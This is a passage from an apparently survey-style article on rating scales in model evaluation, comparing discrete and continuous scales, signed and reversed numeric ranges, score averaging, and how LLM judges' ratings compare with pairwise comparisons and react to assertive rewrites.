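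Roitero found that scores on a 0-to-100 scale agreed better with expert judgements than magnitude estimates, which have no upper limit. This was still true when he used fewer workers per document. He attributes the advantage to the normalization that magnitude estimates require, which makes scores harder to compare across raters and topics. The workers also used a slider for one scale and a text box for the other.

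For the 0-to-100 scores, plain averages were more accurate than averages of normalized scores. One might expect the opposite from the translation experiments, but each of Roitero's workers rated only eight documents at a time. With so few, a worker's low average may reflect irrelevant documents rather than strict rating.

### The number of levels and the words beside them

Psychologists have long studied how the number of response options affects measurement. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Simms and colleagues gave people the same personality questionnaires but randomly varied the number of response options from two to eleven. Measurements were often less precise with four or fewer options, and using more than six generally did not improve precision.

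Medo and Wakeling also summarize the wider literature as finding little benefit beyond about seven levels. They add that two or three levels may be enough if researchers only want an average over many people, but that studying differences between individuals requires a finer scale. Likewise, a developer comparing two language models over thousands of answers can use coarse ratings, but those ratings will produce more ties when the developer needs to rank two particular answers from only a few ratings.

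Personality questionnaires also usually add up the answers to many questions, as Likert's original method did. Results from them may therefore understate how much a few extra levels would help when a rater gives a model's output a single rating.

Studies of response format in other fields have had mixed results. Belz and Kow cite one on pain in which a continuous scale did better, and one by Svensson (2000) on how easily students could follow lectures, in which a discrete scale did better. Medo and Wakeling cite Svensson's paper and one by Preston and Colman (2000) as evidence that finer scales have no major disadvantages. These two readings of Svensson are compatible if the discrete scale's advantage was small, but the result gives little support for continuous scales.

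Comparisons of continuous and discrete scales often change the wording too. Belz and Kow described each of their seven discrete levels but labelled only the ends of their slider. The descriptions could have made the discrete format look better by helping raters, or worse by confusing them. Even the wording of end labels can matter. Graham and colleagues point to research in which patients' ratings of their own health depended heavily on the exact wording.

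Translation researchers have since found that annotators agreed more when they used XSTS, a scale with defined levels, than when they used the common 0-to-100 method, according to Slator's *Meta Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*. But annotators using XSTS rate only how closely a translation matches the original's meaning, which may be easier to agree on than overall quality. Evaluators still varied widely in how they applied the scores, even after instruction and training.

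Training and instructions could therefore matter as much as the format. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* examines annotators who scored the same translations from 0 to 100 in a 2022 evaluation. It finds that small features of the interface can affect their behavior, and raises the question of whether further instruction would change the results. Experience alone may not help. In Santhanam and Shaikh's study, workers who had previously evaluated dialogue systems were less consistent than those who hadn't. Some of the gap is because the experienced groups were smaller. But with the fixed reference, their ICC for readability was only 0.37, while the formula above predicts about 0.77 for seven typical workers.

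Developers can combine a slider with written levels by using a graphic rating scale, which places descriptions along a continuous line. A rater can then mark a point between "good" and "very good" and still know what both mean. Belz and Kow didn't test this design, but they cite a study of breathlessness in which such a scale performed as well as a discrete one.

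## Do an LLM judge's scores change when the scale changes?

A developer can change an LLM judge's scale by editing one line of its prompt. If the scale only affected how the judge writes down a score, an answer that gets 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 would get 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. To test this, researchers normalize the scores, rescaling them so that the lowest possible value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. All three scores in this example become 0.8.

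Normalized scores can differ between scales even if the judge treats every scale the same way. Whole-number scales require rounding, and a judge that samples its answers may score the same text differently each time. To isolate the effect of the scale, researchers therefore need to know how much scores vary when the judge repeats the task on one scale.

### Repeated runs on one scale

*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) measured how much LLM judges' scores vary within and between scales. The judges scored texts from 1 to 5, from 1 to 10, on five worded levels from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and with a yes or no. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when scores match perfectly and about 0 when they match only by chance.

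In a small test on the harmlessness of chatbot answers, GPT-4 scored each answer five times at a temperature of 1. Its alpha was 0.95 on a 1 to 5 scale, 0.96 on a 1 to 10 scale, 0.84 on the worded levels and 0.88 for yes or no. Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, had alphas of 0.68, 0.80, 0.37 and 0.53 on the same scales, in the same order.

If two scales differ only in noise, the agreement between them should be roughly the square root of the product of these values. This formula is meant for correlations, so it is only a guide here. The table compares the predicted agreement with the agreement Lee, Hong and Thorne observed.

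| Scales compared | Llama 2, predicted | Llama 2, observed | GPT-4, predicted | GPT-4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 1 to 5 and worded levels | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Yes or no and 1 to 10 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Expanding the scale from five numbers to ten changed the scores little beyond the usual noise. Replacing the numbers with words made Llama 2's scores almost unrelated to its earlier ones, but didn't affect GPT-4's.

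A low temperature makes a judge's scores more repeatable, but it doesn't make its scales interchangeable. At a temperature of 0.1, Llama 2's alpha for repeated scores rose to 0.95 on the 1 to 5 scale and was almost 1 on the 1 to 10 scale. But the agreement between the two scales stayed at 0.69, far below the 0.97 that the formula now predicts. A likely reason is that a low temperature makes the judge pick its most likely score nearly every time. If 3 is slightly more likely than 4 on one scale, and the equivalent of 4 is slightly more likely on the other, the judge will consistently give different scores on the two scales.

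### Ranges of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three numeric ranges. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral 7B, scored the same 150 items on every range. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks. The students used each range in a separate session, usually at least a week apart. Both students and models could give fractional scores on every range, so the experiment tests numeric range rather than discrete levels.

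The table gives the absolute-agreement ICC between the students' average score and the judges' average score for each item.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
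| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the best agreement and 0–10 the worst, though they note that the best scale can depend on the benchmark. They give no confidence intervals, but a standard approximation puts the overall ICC between about 0.80 and 0.89 for 0–5 and between 0.74 and 0.85 for 0–10. Although these intervals overlap, the difference between the scales could be more certain than either figure, because both were tested on the same items. Resampling the items would show how certain it is.

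The uncertainty is much larger for a single benchmark, which has only 25 items. On MT-Bench, the intervals are roughly 0.17 to 0.75 for the 0–5 scale and 0.24 to 0.78 for the 0–10 scale, so the apparent advantage of the 0–10 scale could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also repeated the comparison for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini at four temperatures, which gives an idea of the noise. The 0–5 range came out clearly ahead in only five of the eight tests, and 0–10 came last in five, though the researchers describe the order of the ranges as relatively stable. Gemini's agreement with people on 0–100 rose from 0.704 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.784 at 1.0. This change of 0.08 within a single range is larger than the overall gap of 0.048 between 0–5 and 0–10.

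The weak result for 0–10 may also come from the students rather than the judges. The judges agreed with one another slightly more on 0–10 than on the other ranges. Agreement among the six female students was almost the same on 0–5 and 0–10 (0.933 and 0.932), but among the six male students it fell from 0.904 to 0.836. The men's agreement with the judges fell by 0.088 and the women's by 0.026. With only six people in each group, one or two careless sessions could have caused these differences.

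Li and colleagues also compared each judge with itself across the three ranges, this time using all 5,497 items. On toxicity and moral decisions, the average ICC was about 0.95. On MT-Bench, the average was 0.74, and the judges' ICCs ranged from 0.87 for Llama to 0.48 for Mistral. On SummEval, they ranged from 0.90 for Gemini to 0.60 for Mistral. MT-Bench and SummEval are the closest to ordinary preference scores because they contain chatbot answers and summaries rated for quality.

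The judges ran at a temperature of 1, and the researchers don't report how well each judge's scores agreed across repeated runs on the same range. Some of the lower agreement on MT-Bench and SummEval could therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

Part of the difference in ICC between MT-Bench and ToxiGen may also come from the items, since an ICC depends on how much their scores vary. On the 0–5 scale, the judges' and students' scores differed by an average of 8.5% of the range on MT-Bench and 13.0% on ToxiGen, although the ICC was much higher on ToxiGen.

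*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a 0–5 scale because recent work describes it as the "best-aligned discrete scale". Li and colleagues' experiment can't support that description because no one had to choose from discrete levels.

### Format, range and sign

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) varied the response format as well. Their 16 scales combine two formats (any number or whole numbers only) with four ranges (3, 5, 11 or 21 points). Each combination has a signed version centered on 0, such as −5 to 5, and an unsigned version without negative numbers, such as 0 to 10. Five models from 2026, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored 1,700 news sentences for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity.

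The researchers compared pairs of scales that differ in only one respect. For each pair, they measured how far a text's normalized score moved on average. They also divided the normalized range into equal thirds (low, middle and high) and counted how many texts changed category.

| What changed | Average movement | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Range | 0.098 | 18.2% |
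| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

Rounding explains some of the effect of format. On a scale with *K* evenly spaced levels, neighboring levels are 1/(*K* − 1) apart after normalization. The nearest level is at most half that distance away, and for evenly spread scores the average distance is

$$\frac{1}{4(K-1)}$$

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them to the nearest of 3 evenly spaced levels changes them by 0.125 on average, compared with 0.0125 for 21 levels. Rounding also moves some scores into a different third of the range. With 3 levels, a score of 0.30 is in the low third but rounds to 0.5, which is in the middle third. The same happens to any score between 1/4 and 1/3, while scores between 2/3 and 3/4 move from the top third to the middle. Together, these two intervals make up 16.7% of the range, compared with 1.7% for the equivalent intervals with 21 levels.

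| Points | Movement from rounding alone | Observed movement | Category changes from rounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.146 | 16.7% |
| 21 | 0.0125 | 0.078 | 1.7% |

Jo and colleagues found that 18.2% to 20.1% of texts changed category at every scale length. Rounding could therefore account for most of the effect on a 3-point scale, but not on a 21-point scale. This holds even if the scores are unevenly distributed, because rounding to one of 21 levels moves a score by at most 0.025.

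The remaining effect isn't necessarily due to format. The models sampled their answers, so scores could differ between runs even on the same scale, and Jo and colleagues don't report a repeated run that would measure this. If a judge's normalized scores varied randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, two runs on the same scale would differ by 0.056 on average. The reported confidence intervals are narrow (0.097 to 0.099 for format), but they only describe uncertainty about which texts were in the sample. The 0.098 estimate still includes the variation between runs.

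Switching the format also changed the wording of some prompts. Every prompt described the low end, middle and high end of the scale, but those for whole-number scales with more than three points also named levels in between. For example, the 5-point toxicity scale added "slightly" and "strongly" toxic.

Changing a scale's range can also change the normalized score when the judge's label stays the same. Among the whole-number scales for political leaning, the 3-point scale starts at "left" and the 5-point scale starts at "far left". A text that the judge labels "left" on both scales therefore gets a normalized score of 0 on the first and 0.25 on the second. This may be one reason why changing the range moved scores by 0.128 on whole-number scales and only 0.068 on continuous ones.

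The scale most clearly affected toxicity scores. The judges put 47% to 52% of comments in the high category on continuous signed scales, compared with 12% to 22% on continuous unsigned scales. Random variation between runs wouldn't produce such a large shift in one direction. Jo and colleagues suggest that the judges took 0 to mean "not toxic", although the prompt gave that meaning to the lowest score. A mildly rude comment scored 1 would then have a normalized score of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, but 0.6 on a scale from −5 to 5.

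In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found the same problem with a signed scale. Ten models rated about 1,000 sentences for sentiment or toxicity on four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. The researchers converted all scores to the 1–7 scale and compared them with people's average ratings. On the −3 to 3 scale, the judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average.

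Changing the scale shifted a judge's average toxicity score by 0.19 points on average, but by only 0.07 among the three unsigned scales. For sentiment, the shift was 0.06. These effects look much smaller than those in the previous experiment, where a movement of 0.098 is equivalent to about 0.6 points on a 1–7 scale. However, Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured the shift in the average, while Jo and colleagues measured how far individual scores moved. If half the scores rise by a point and half fall by a point, the average doesn't change. A developer who compares two models' average scores can therefore worry less about the scale than one who selects individual answers.

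Judges using the 0–1 and 0–100 scales came closer to people's ratings, with an average error of 0.44 points per sentence compared with 0.55 for the two seven-level scales. This comparison favors the finer scales because the seven-level group includes the troublesome signed scale, and because people's average ratings can be fractions, which judges using seven levels could only round to the nearest level.

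### What carries over to ratings of model outputs

Neither experiment measured the quality of answers, so their estimates of the effect's size probably don't transfer to it. In Jo and colleagues' experiment, 8% to 10% of texts changed category for sentiment, but 29% to 40% did for toxicity. There is no obvious way to tell where helpfulness would fall.

The problem with signed scales may carry over to LLM judges if they treat helpfulness as an amount. A 0 could then mean "no help at all" on a scale from 0 to 10 but "average" on a scale from −5 to 5, and a judge might confuse the two. In a graded comparison, 0 naturally means a tie, so a signed scale such as −3 to 3 fits better.

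A change in scores also doesn't show which scale is more accurate. In the same experiment, the judges' rankings of film reviews correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 to 0.95 across all models, prompts and scales. The 3-point whole-number scales, which produce many ties, had the lowest correlations, at 0.87 to 0.90. The evidence on toxicity is weaker because the human labels record how many people found a comment toxic rather than how toxic they found it.

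### Reversing the numbers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested judges on model outputs and included repeated runs as a baseline. They kept the description of every level but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They converted each reversed score back by subtracting it from 6, or from 11 on a ten-level scale. A judge that follows the descriptions should get the same score as on the original scale.

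Seven judges scored outputs from five benchmarks at a temperature of 0. For five of the judges, the table shows how often the score stayed exactly the same when the numbers were reversed, and how often it stayed the same on a second run with the original numbers.

| Judge | SummEval, reversed | SummEval, repeated | MT-Bench, reversed | MT-Bench, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | 97.7% | 62.3% | 95.6% |
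| gpt-oss-120B | 70.5% | 78.2% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 77.9% | 80.6% | 52.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.2% | 90.1% | 50.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 86.2% | 58.9% | 74.4% |

The figures for MT-Bench are lower partly because an exact match is harder on its ten-level scale than on SummEval's five-level scale. Qwen repeated its MT-Bench scores less than two-thirds of the time, even with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.

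Reversal lowered agreement further in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. On SummEval, Gemma and GPT-5.4 both match their original scores about 81% of the time after reversal, but Gemma is more sensitive to reversal itself. Most of GPT-5.4's disagreement also appears when it repeats the original task, whereas Gemma almost always repeats its score unless the numbers change. Averaging several runs on one scale would therefore help GPT-5.4 but do little for Gemma.

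Subtracting one percentage from the other is an imperfect correction, because a judge that already often disagrees with itself has less room to get worse. Reversing the scale is also an unusually difficult change, since models have probably seen far more scales where a high number is good. These results therefore don't predict how much scores would move between 1–5 and 1–10, but they show that the number attached to a description can affect which description the judge chooses.

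Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each answer with the scale in both directions and averaging the two converted scores. They report that this makes the scores depend less on the scale's direction without weakening agreement with people, but it requires a second run.

### Favored numbers

Judges may also tend to give certain numbers regardless of the answer they are scoring. When Jo and colleagues used continuous scales, scores clustered at whole numbers and midpoints, much as people using a 0–100 scale favor multiples of ten. Some of the clustering at the midpoint came from the instructions, which told the judge to use the midpoint for texts with mixed or missing evidence of political leaning.

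An LLM judge can favor a score away from the middle of the scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a judge that prefers 4. But *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a paper on clinical scoring, cites several reports that judges avoid both ends of a scale.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured these preferences by asking models for a random number in the scale's range. A model with no preference would give every number the same probability. They then used any departure from this to correct the judge's token probabilities. For a scale from 0 to *N*, the corrected probability of score *y* is proportional to

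$$P(y)\left(\frac{1/(N+1)}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Here *P*(*y*) is the judge's original probability, $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ is the model's probability of choosing *y* as a random number, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose a model picks 3 half the time and 4 one time in six when asked for a random number from 0 to 5. When it judges an answer, it gives 3 a probability of 0.60 and 4 a probability of 0.40. With λ at 0.5, the correction multiplies the first probability by 0.58 and leaves the second unchanged. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.46 for 3 and 0.54 for 4, and the expected score rises from 3.40 to 3.54.

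The researchers tried this on five small open models, sometimes putting the scoring instructions before the request for a random number. With those instructions, the average rank correlation with people's ratings of summaries rose from 0.34 to 0.38, and the mean squared error fell by about half. But on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. Correcting a preference for certain numbers can't fix a correlation that low, because it means the judges could barely tell which answers people found helpful.

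Asato and colleagues also found that the preferences vary between models, tasks and score ranges, so a developer who changes the scale would need to measure them again.

### Rubrics and level descriptions

Adding a detailed rubric barely changed how sensitive a judge was to the scale. Jo and colleagues used a rubric that split each attribute into several dimensions, such as insults, threats and profanity for toxicity, and had the judge score every dimension before giving a final score. The effect of changing the scale differed with and without the rubric by at most 0.007 in the average movement and 0.7 percentage points in the share of texts that changed category.

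More reasoning didn't make the scores much more stable either. Raising the three open models from their lowest to their highest reasoning level reduced the average movement in scores by 0.006 to 0.016. For one of them, Qwen3.8 27B, the share of texts that changed category when the range changed rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff got a better result from long prompts, which explained what each value of the scale meant and included scoring principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples. For toxicity, the average error in a judge's mean score fell from 0.21 points with a minimal prompt to 0.12 with a long one, mostly because the long prompt reduced the problem with the −3 to 3 scale. For sentiment, prompt length made almost no difference.

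The two results are compatible. A list of dimensions covers what to look for but not which number a mildly toxic comment should get. An explanation of each value specifies the number, so it is more likely to help if judges are misreading the 0 on a signed scale. But the long prompts also added examples and reasoning steps, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of explaining each value.

Replacing numbers with words can also make scores less consistent. In Lee, Hong and Thorne's experiments, most judges' repeated scores were less consistent on a scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree" than on a scale from 1 to 5. The labels didn't describe what an answer at each level looks like. Longer definitions of the attribute generally made repeated scores more consistent, though not for every judge and scale.

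*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that changing the order of a rubric's levels, or the symbols used for them, affected scores somewhat but usually left their overall distribution much the same. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, a small model. Changing the score attached to a reference answer had a much larger effect. Similarly, a reference with a fixed score raised people's average ratings.

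## Can ratings be averaged, and do they agree with direct comparisons?

To compare two systems, developers usually collect ratings of many outputs and average them. Suppose a rater gives two outputs from system A a 3 each, and two from system B a 2 and a 5. B has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. But if the rater values levels 1 to 5 at 0, 1, 4, 4.5 and 5, which keeps the levels in the same order, A's outputs average 4 and B's only 3.

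The risk depends on how the ratings are spread. The average worth of a system's outputs is

$$\bar{u} = u_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{5} (u_k - u_{k-1})\,S_k$$

where $u_k$ is the worth of level *k* and $S_k$ is the share of outputs rated *k* or higher. All of A's outputs reach level 3, compared with half of B's, but half of B's reach levels 4 and 5, and none of A's do. The result therefore depends on whether the step from 2 to 3 is bigger than the steps from 3 to 5 put together. If one system has at least as large a share as the other at or above every level, no spacing of the levels can put it behind. Developers can easily check this before they rely on a difference in means.

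### The argument against averaged Likert ratings

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, use ideas from economics to treat a system as a lottery over texts and a rating as an estimate of a text's utility, meaning how good the rater finds it. The average rating then estimates the system's expected utility. Comparing averages identifies the system a rater prefers only if the ratings measure utility properly and the rater prefers the system with higher expected utility.

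One of their objections is the problem of unequal steps. They cite a survey by Amidei and colleagues in which 31 of 38 papers using Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one of them justified it. (*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) attributes a count of 68 out of 85 to Amidei and colleagues, which is nearly the same share.)

Average ratings can mislead even when the levels are evenly spaced, because raters have to round. Suppose a rater's opinion is a number from 0 to 5, which the rater rounds up to a whole level. System X's two outputs are both worth 3.0, so they get 3 and 3. System Y's are worth 2.1 and 3.1, so they get 3 and 4. X is better by 0.4 on average, but Y's mean rating is higher by 0.5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that the order reverses whenever rounding adds more to the worse system's mean than to the better system's, and the extra amount is larger than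 the real difference between them. Here rounding adds 0.9 to Y's mean and nothing to X's. A reversal is only possible when the systems are less than a level apart, and it is unlikely if both systems' outputs vary widely in quality, because rounding then adds about half a level to each mean.

Their other objections also apply to sliders. An average lets good outputs make up for terrible ones, which a rater may not accept. For example, if a company can't use a chatbot that sometimes swears at customers, the quality of its other replies doesn't matter.

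Raters may also use different parts of a scale. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example, one rater scores from 0 to 10 and another from 90 to 100. This would distort the comparison if they rated different systems. If both rate both systems, the constant gap between them cancels, but a rater who uses the whole scale would still have more influence on the average than one who stays within ten points. Standardizing each rater's scores helps, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't consider it a full solution. Scores are safe to combine if all raters agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same two values. In translation, a correct and an incorrect reference could serve as those outputs, but short-story writing has no single best output.

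They recommend combining such references, where available, with a continuous scale. A slider removes the rounding, but its scores can still be ordinal, so it addresses only part of their own argument.

### Asking about whole systems

System-level probabilistic assessment (SPA) is a proposed method for evaluating open-ended writing. Each annotator reads several outputs from two systems, written for the same prompts, and then estimates the percentage chance that system X writes better than system Y. Researchers average these estimates and test whether the average differs from 50%. Annotators decide for themselves how much weight to give a dreadful story relative to an excellent one.

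Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowdworkers judge stories with both SPA and five-level ratings. The stories were by human writers and four sizes of GPT-3 (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest). The researchers expected people to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to Ada's, and to have no preference between human stories and Davinci's. One asterisk marks a difference significant at the 10% level, and three mark one significant at the 1% level.

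| Comparison | Expected | SPA, chance that the first is better | Difference in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and human | Human better | 42.0%* | −0.82*** |
| Babbage and Ada | Babbage better | 68.8%*** | 0.64*** |
| Curie and Babbage | Curie better | 63.0%*** | 0.32 |
| Davinci and Curie | Davinci better | 57.5%*** | 0.24 |
| Human and Davinci | No difference | 54.4% | −0.39* |

By the paper's count, SPA recovers all five expected results and ratings recover two. That count depends on the 10% significance threshold. At the more common 5% level, SPA would no longer show a preference for human stories over Ada's, and ratings would no longer show a preference for Davinci's stories over human ones, so SPA would recover four of the expected results and ratings three.

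The larger model was rated higher in every comparison, and the two differences that were not statistically significant were small. A gap of 0.24 is 6% of the range of a five-level scale. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) uses simulations to show that a typical evaluation, with three ratings for each of 100 items, is too small to detect a 5% difference reliably. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that their own tests had almost complete statistical power for differences of the size they observed. That can't be true of the two nonsignificant comparisons, because tests with so much power would have detected those differences.

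The expectation about Davinci is also doubtful because it is based on earlier evidence that people couldn't tell its writing from a person's. People can like one story more than another without knowing who wrote either. Since only SPA involves a comparison, its advantage over the ratings may come from comparing rather than from avoiding averages.

SPA measures how sure people are that one system is better, but not how much better it is. It also doesn't score individual outputs, so it can't replace ratings when a developer needs to select particular answers or train on them.

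### When averages are good enough

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether ratings can be averaged. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* supports the position of Geoff Norman, a specialist in research methods for medical education. He used real and simulated data to argue that t tests and similar methods remain dependable on Likert ratings. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue that using such methods on these ratings can produce false alarms, miss real effects and even reverse them. For one pair of films, an analysis of the mean ratings and their preferred model strongly supported opposite conclusions.

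That model, called ordered probit, assumes that opinions follow a normal curve and that the level a rater picks depends on which thresholds the opinion passes. It estimates the thresholds from the data, so the levels needn't be equally spaced. Here is an invented case with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5:

| System | Average opinion | Standard deviation | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.93 |
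| Y | 4.6 | 0.5 | 4.57 |

Raters have a higher average opinion of X than of Y, but X's mean rating is much lower because the scale stops at 5 and doesn't show how good X's best outputs are. However, the estimate of those outputs' quality comes only from the assumed shape of the curve. If no output can be better than a 5, Y is the better system.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A t test can reliably show whether a difference in mean ratings is due to chance even when the mean is a poor guide to which system people think is better. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) makes a similar distinction, and advises researchers to examine the assumptions of their tests instead of following Stevens's list of permitted calculations. One common defense of averaging applies to Likert's original sums over many statements, so it gives little support for averaging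 single ratings of answers.

Jamieson (2004) adds in *Likert scales* that even if one accepts that the steps between ratings are equal, the ratings are often skewed or polarized. An answer that half the raters love and half hate can have the same mean rating as one that everyone finds ordinary. Researchers who don't want to assume equal steps can use the ordinal regression software that Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain in a tutorial.

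In practice, ratings averaged over many outputs have agreed fairly well with direct comparisons. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that when the organizers of the WMT translation competition tried averaging scores from 0 to 100 in 2016, the resulting ranking of systems correlated strongly with the one from direct comparisons. Agreement is harder to achieve on individual outputs.

### Is the output with the higher rating the one people choose?

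In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5 rate Alpaca-7B's responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose the better of two responses or call them equal. If GPT-3.5 changed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the responses, they recorded a tie. The table compares these choices with the ones that the ratings imply.

| Result | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
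|---|---|---|
| Both methods favor the same response | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both methods give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only the ratings tie | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Only the comparison ties | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| The methods favor opposite responses | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues count the last three rows as inconsistent, which comes to 59% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. In most of these cases, one method gives a tie and the other picks a winner. Outright reversals are much rarer, but among pairs for which both methods pick a winner, the methods contradict each other 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

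The evaluation method can also affect which system looks better. When people compared outputs with those of an older OpenAI model, a system built with comparison data won 45.1% of the time and one built with ratings won 39.2%. When people rated the outputs instead, the two systems scored nearly the same.

### Ties on coarse scales

When a scale has few levels, many outputs will tie. Elangovan and colleagues point out that if raters score 100 items on a five-level scale, at least 20 must get the same score. More levels don't help if the rater doesn't use them. GPT-3.5 rated responses on a seven-level scale but gave most of them a 5 or a 6, so 57% of the pairs it rated were tied.

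Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, attribute most of the conflicts between an LLM judge's scores and its comparisons to coarse scales. They count a conflict when the response with the higher score loses or ties the comparison, and when two responses with equal scores don't tie. To reduce these conflicts, they ask the judge for a score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and use its token probabilities to calculate the expected score. The table gives the percentage of pairs in conflict.

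| Judge | Written score, five levels | Expected score, as in G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 23.2 | 22.6 |

An ordinary expected score already achieves most of the improvement. Some of the improvement also comes simply from breaking ties. When two responses have equal scores but the direct comparison picks one of them, tossing a coin to break the tie would remove the conflict half the time, so a lower conflict rate doesn't prove that the scores are better. TrustJudge's scores were closer than the written scores to human-checked reference scores in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge and the scale, where 50% would mean no difference.

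### Shifting standards

A rater's idea of a 4 can change during a session. Suppose someone slightly prefers answer A to answer B, but rates A after a run of excellent answers and B after a run of bad ones. A may get a 3 and B a 4. In a direct comparison, the rater applies the same strictness to both answers, so it doesn't affect which one they prefer. Standardizing each rater's scores corrects for overall strictness but not for a change partway through. This may be one reason annotators in a 2007 translation study, cited by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, agreed less when they scored outputs than when they ranked them.

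GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons contradicted each other about as often as people's did. Drift during a session can't explain this, because GPT-3.5 rated every response independently.

### Features that stand out side by side

Raters may also look for different things when they see two answers together. Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to explain some of their judgements. In one case, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with annotators rating dense responses higher but preferring accurate ones in comparisons. The explanations suggest that the method affects what people notice, but they don't show in which direction.

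Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether LLM judges change their preference when an answer is rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, rewrote the one the judge had liked less, and asked the judge again. Averaged over four open models, the judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two answers directly, but in only about 9% when it rated them from 1 to 7.

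The gap probably overstates the difference in bias. If two answers were rated 5 and 6 and the assertive tone raised the lower rating to 6, they would tie, and the preference wouldn't count as flipped. In another test, both answers followed every instruction and only one had the added style. The judges gave them identical ratings in 85% to 93% of pairs, but called them equal in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues presumably rounded the ratings, because they computed them from token probabilities, which would almost never match exactly for two different texts. Rounding would hide a small bias along with small differences in quality.

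Some of the flips on MT-Bench may also be reasonable, because a newer model, o3-mini, rewrote the answers, and a judge of general quality could prefer its clearer wording. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style would show how many flips come from the rewriting alone.

Tripathi and colleagues avoided both problems in a further experiment. Their prompts included three formatting instructions that a program could check, so they knew which answer was better. They then made only the worse answer more assertive. When that answer broke one or two of the instructions, the judges' accuracy fell sharply in comparisons but barely changed with ratings. Ties can't inflate the accuracy of ratings here, because a judge is correct only if it scores the better answer higher. This is good evidence that assertiveness sways comparisons more than ratings, though the experiment covered only two judges and one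 kind of task.

Assertive wording could affect leaderboards. Making three low-ranked models' answers more assertive moved those models up considerably in a ranking based on comparisons, but changed a ranking based on ratings less.

### Noise

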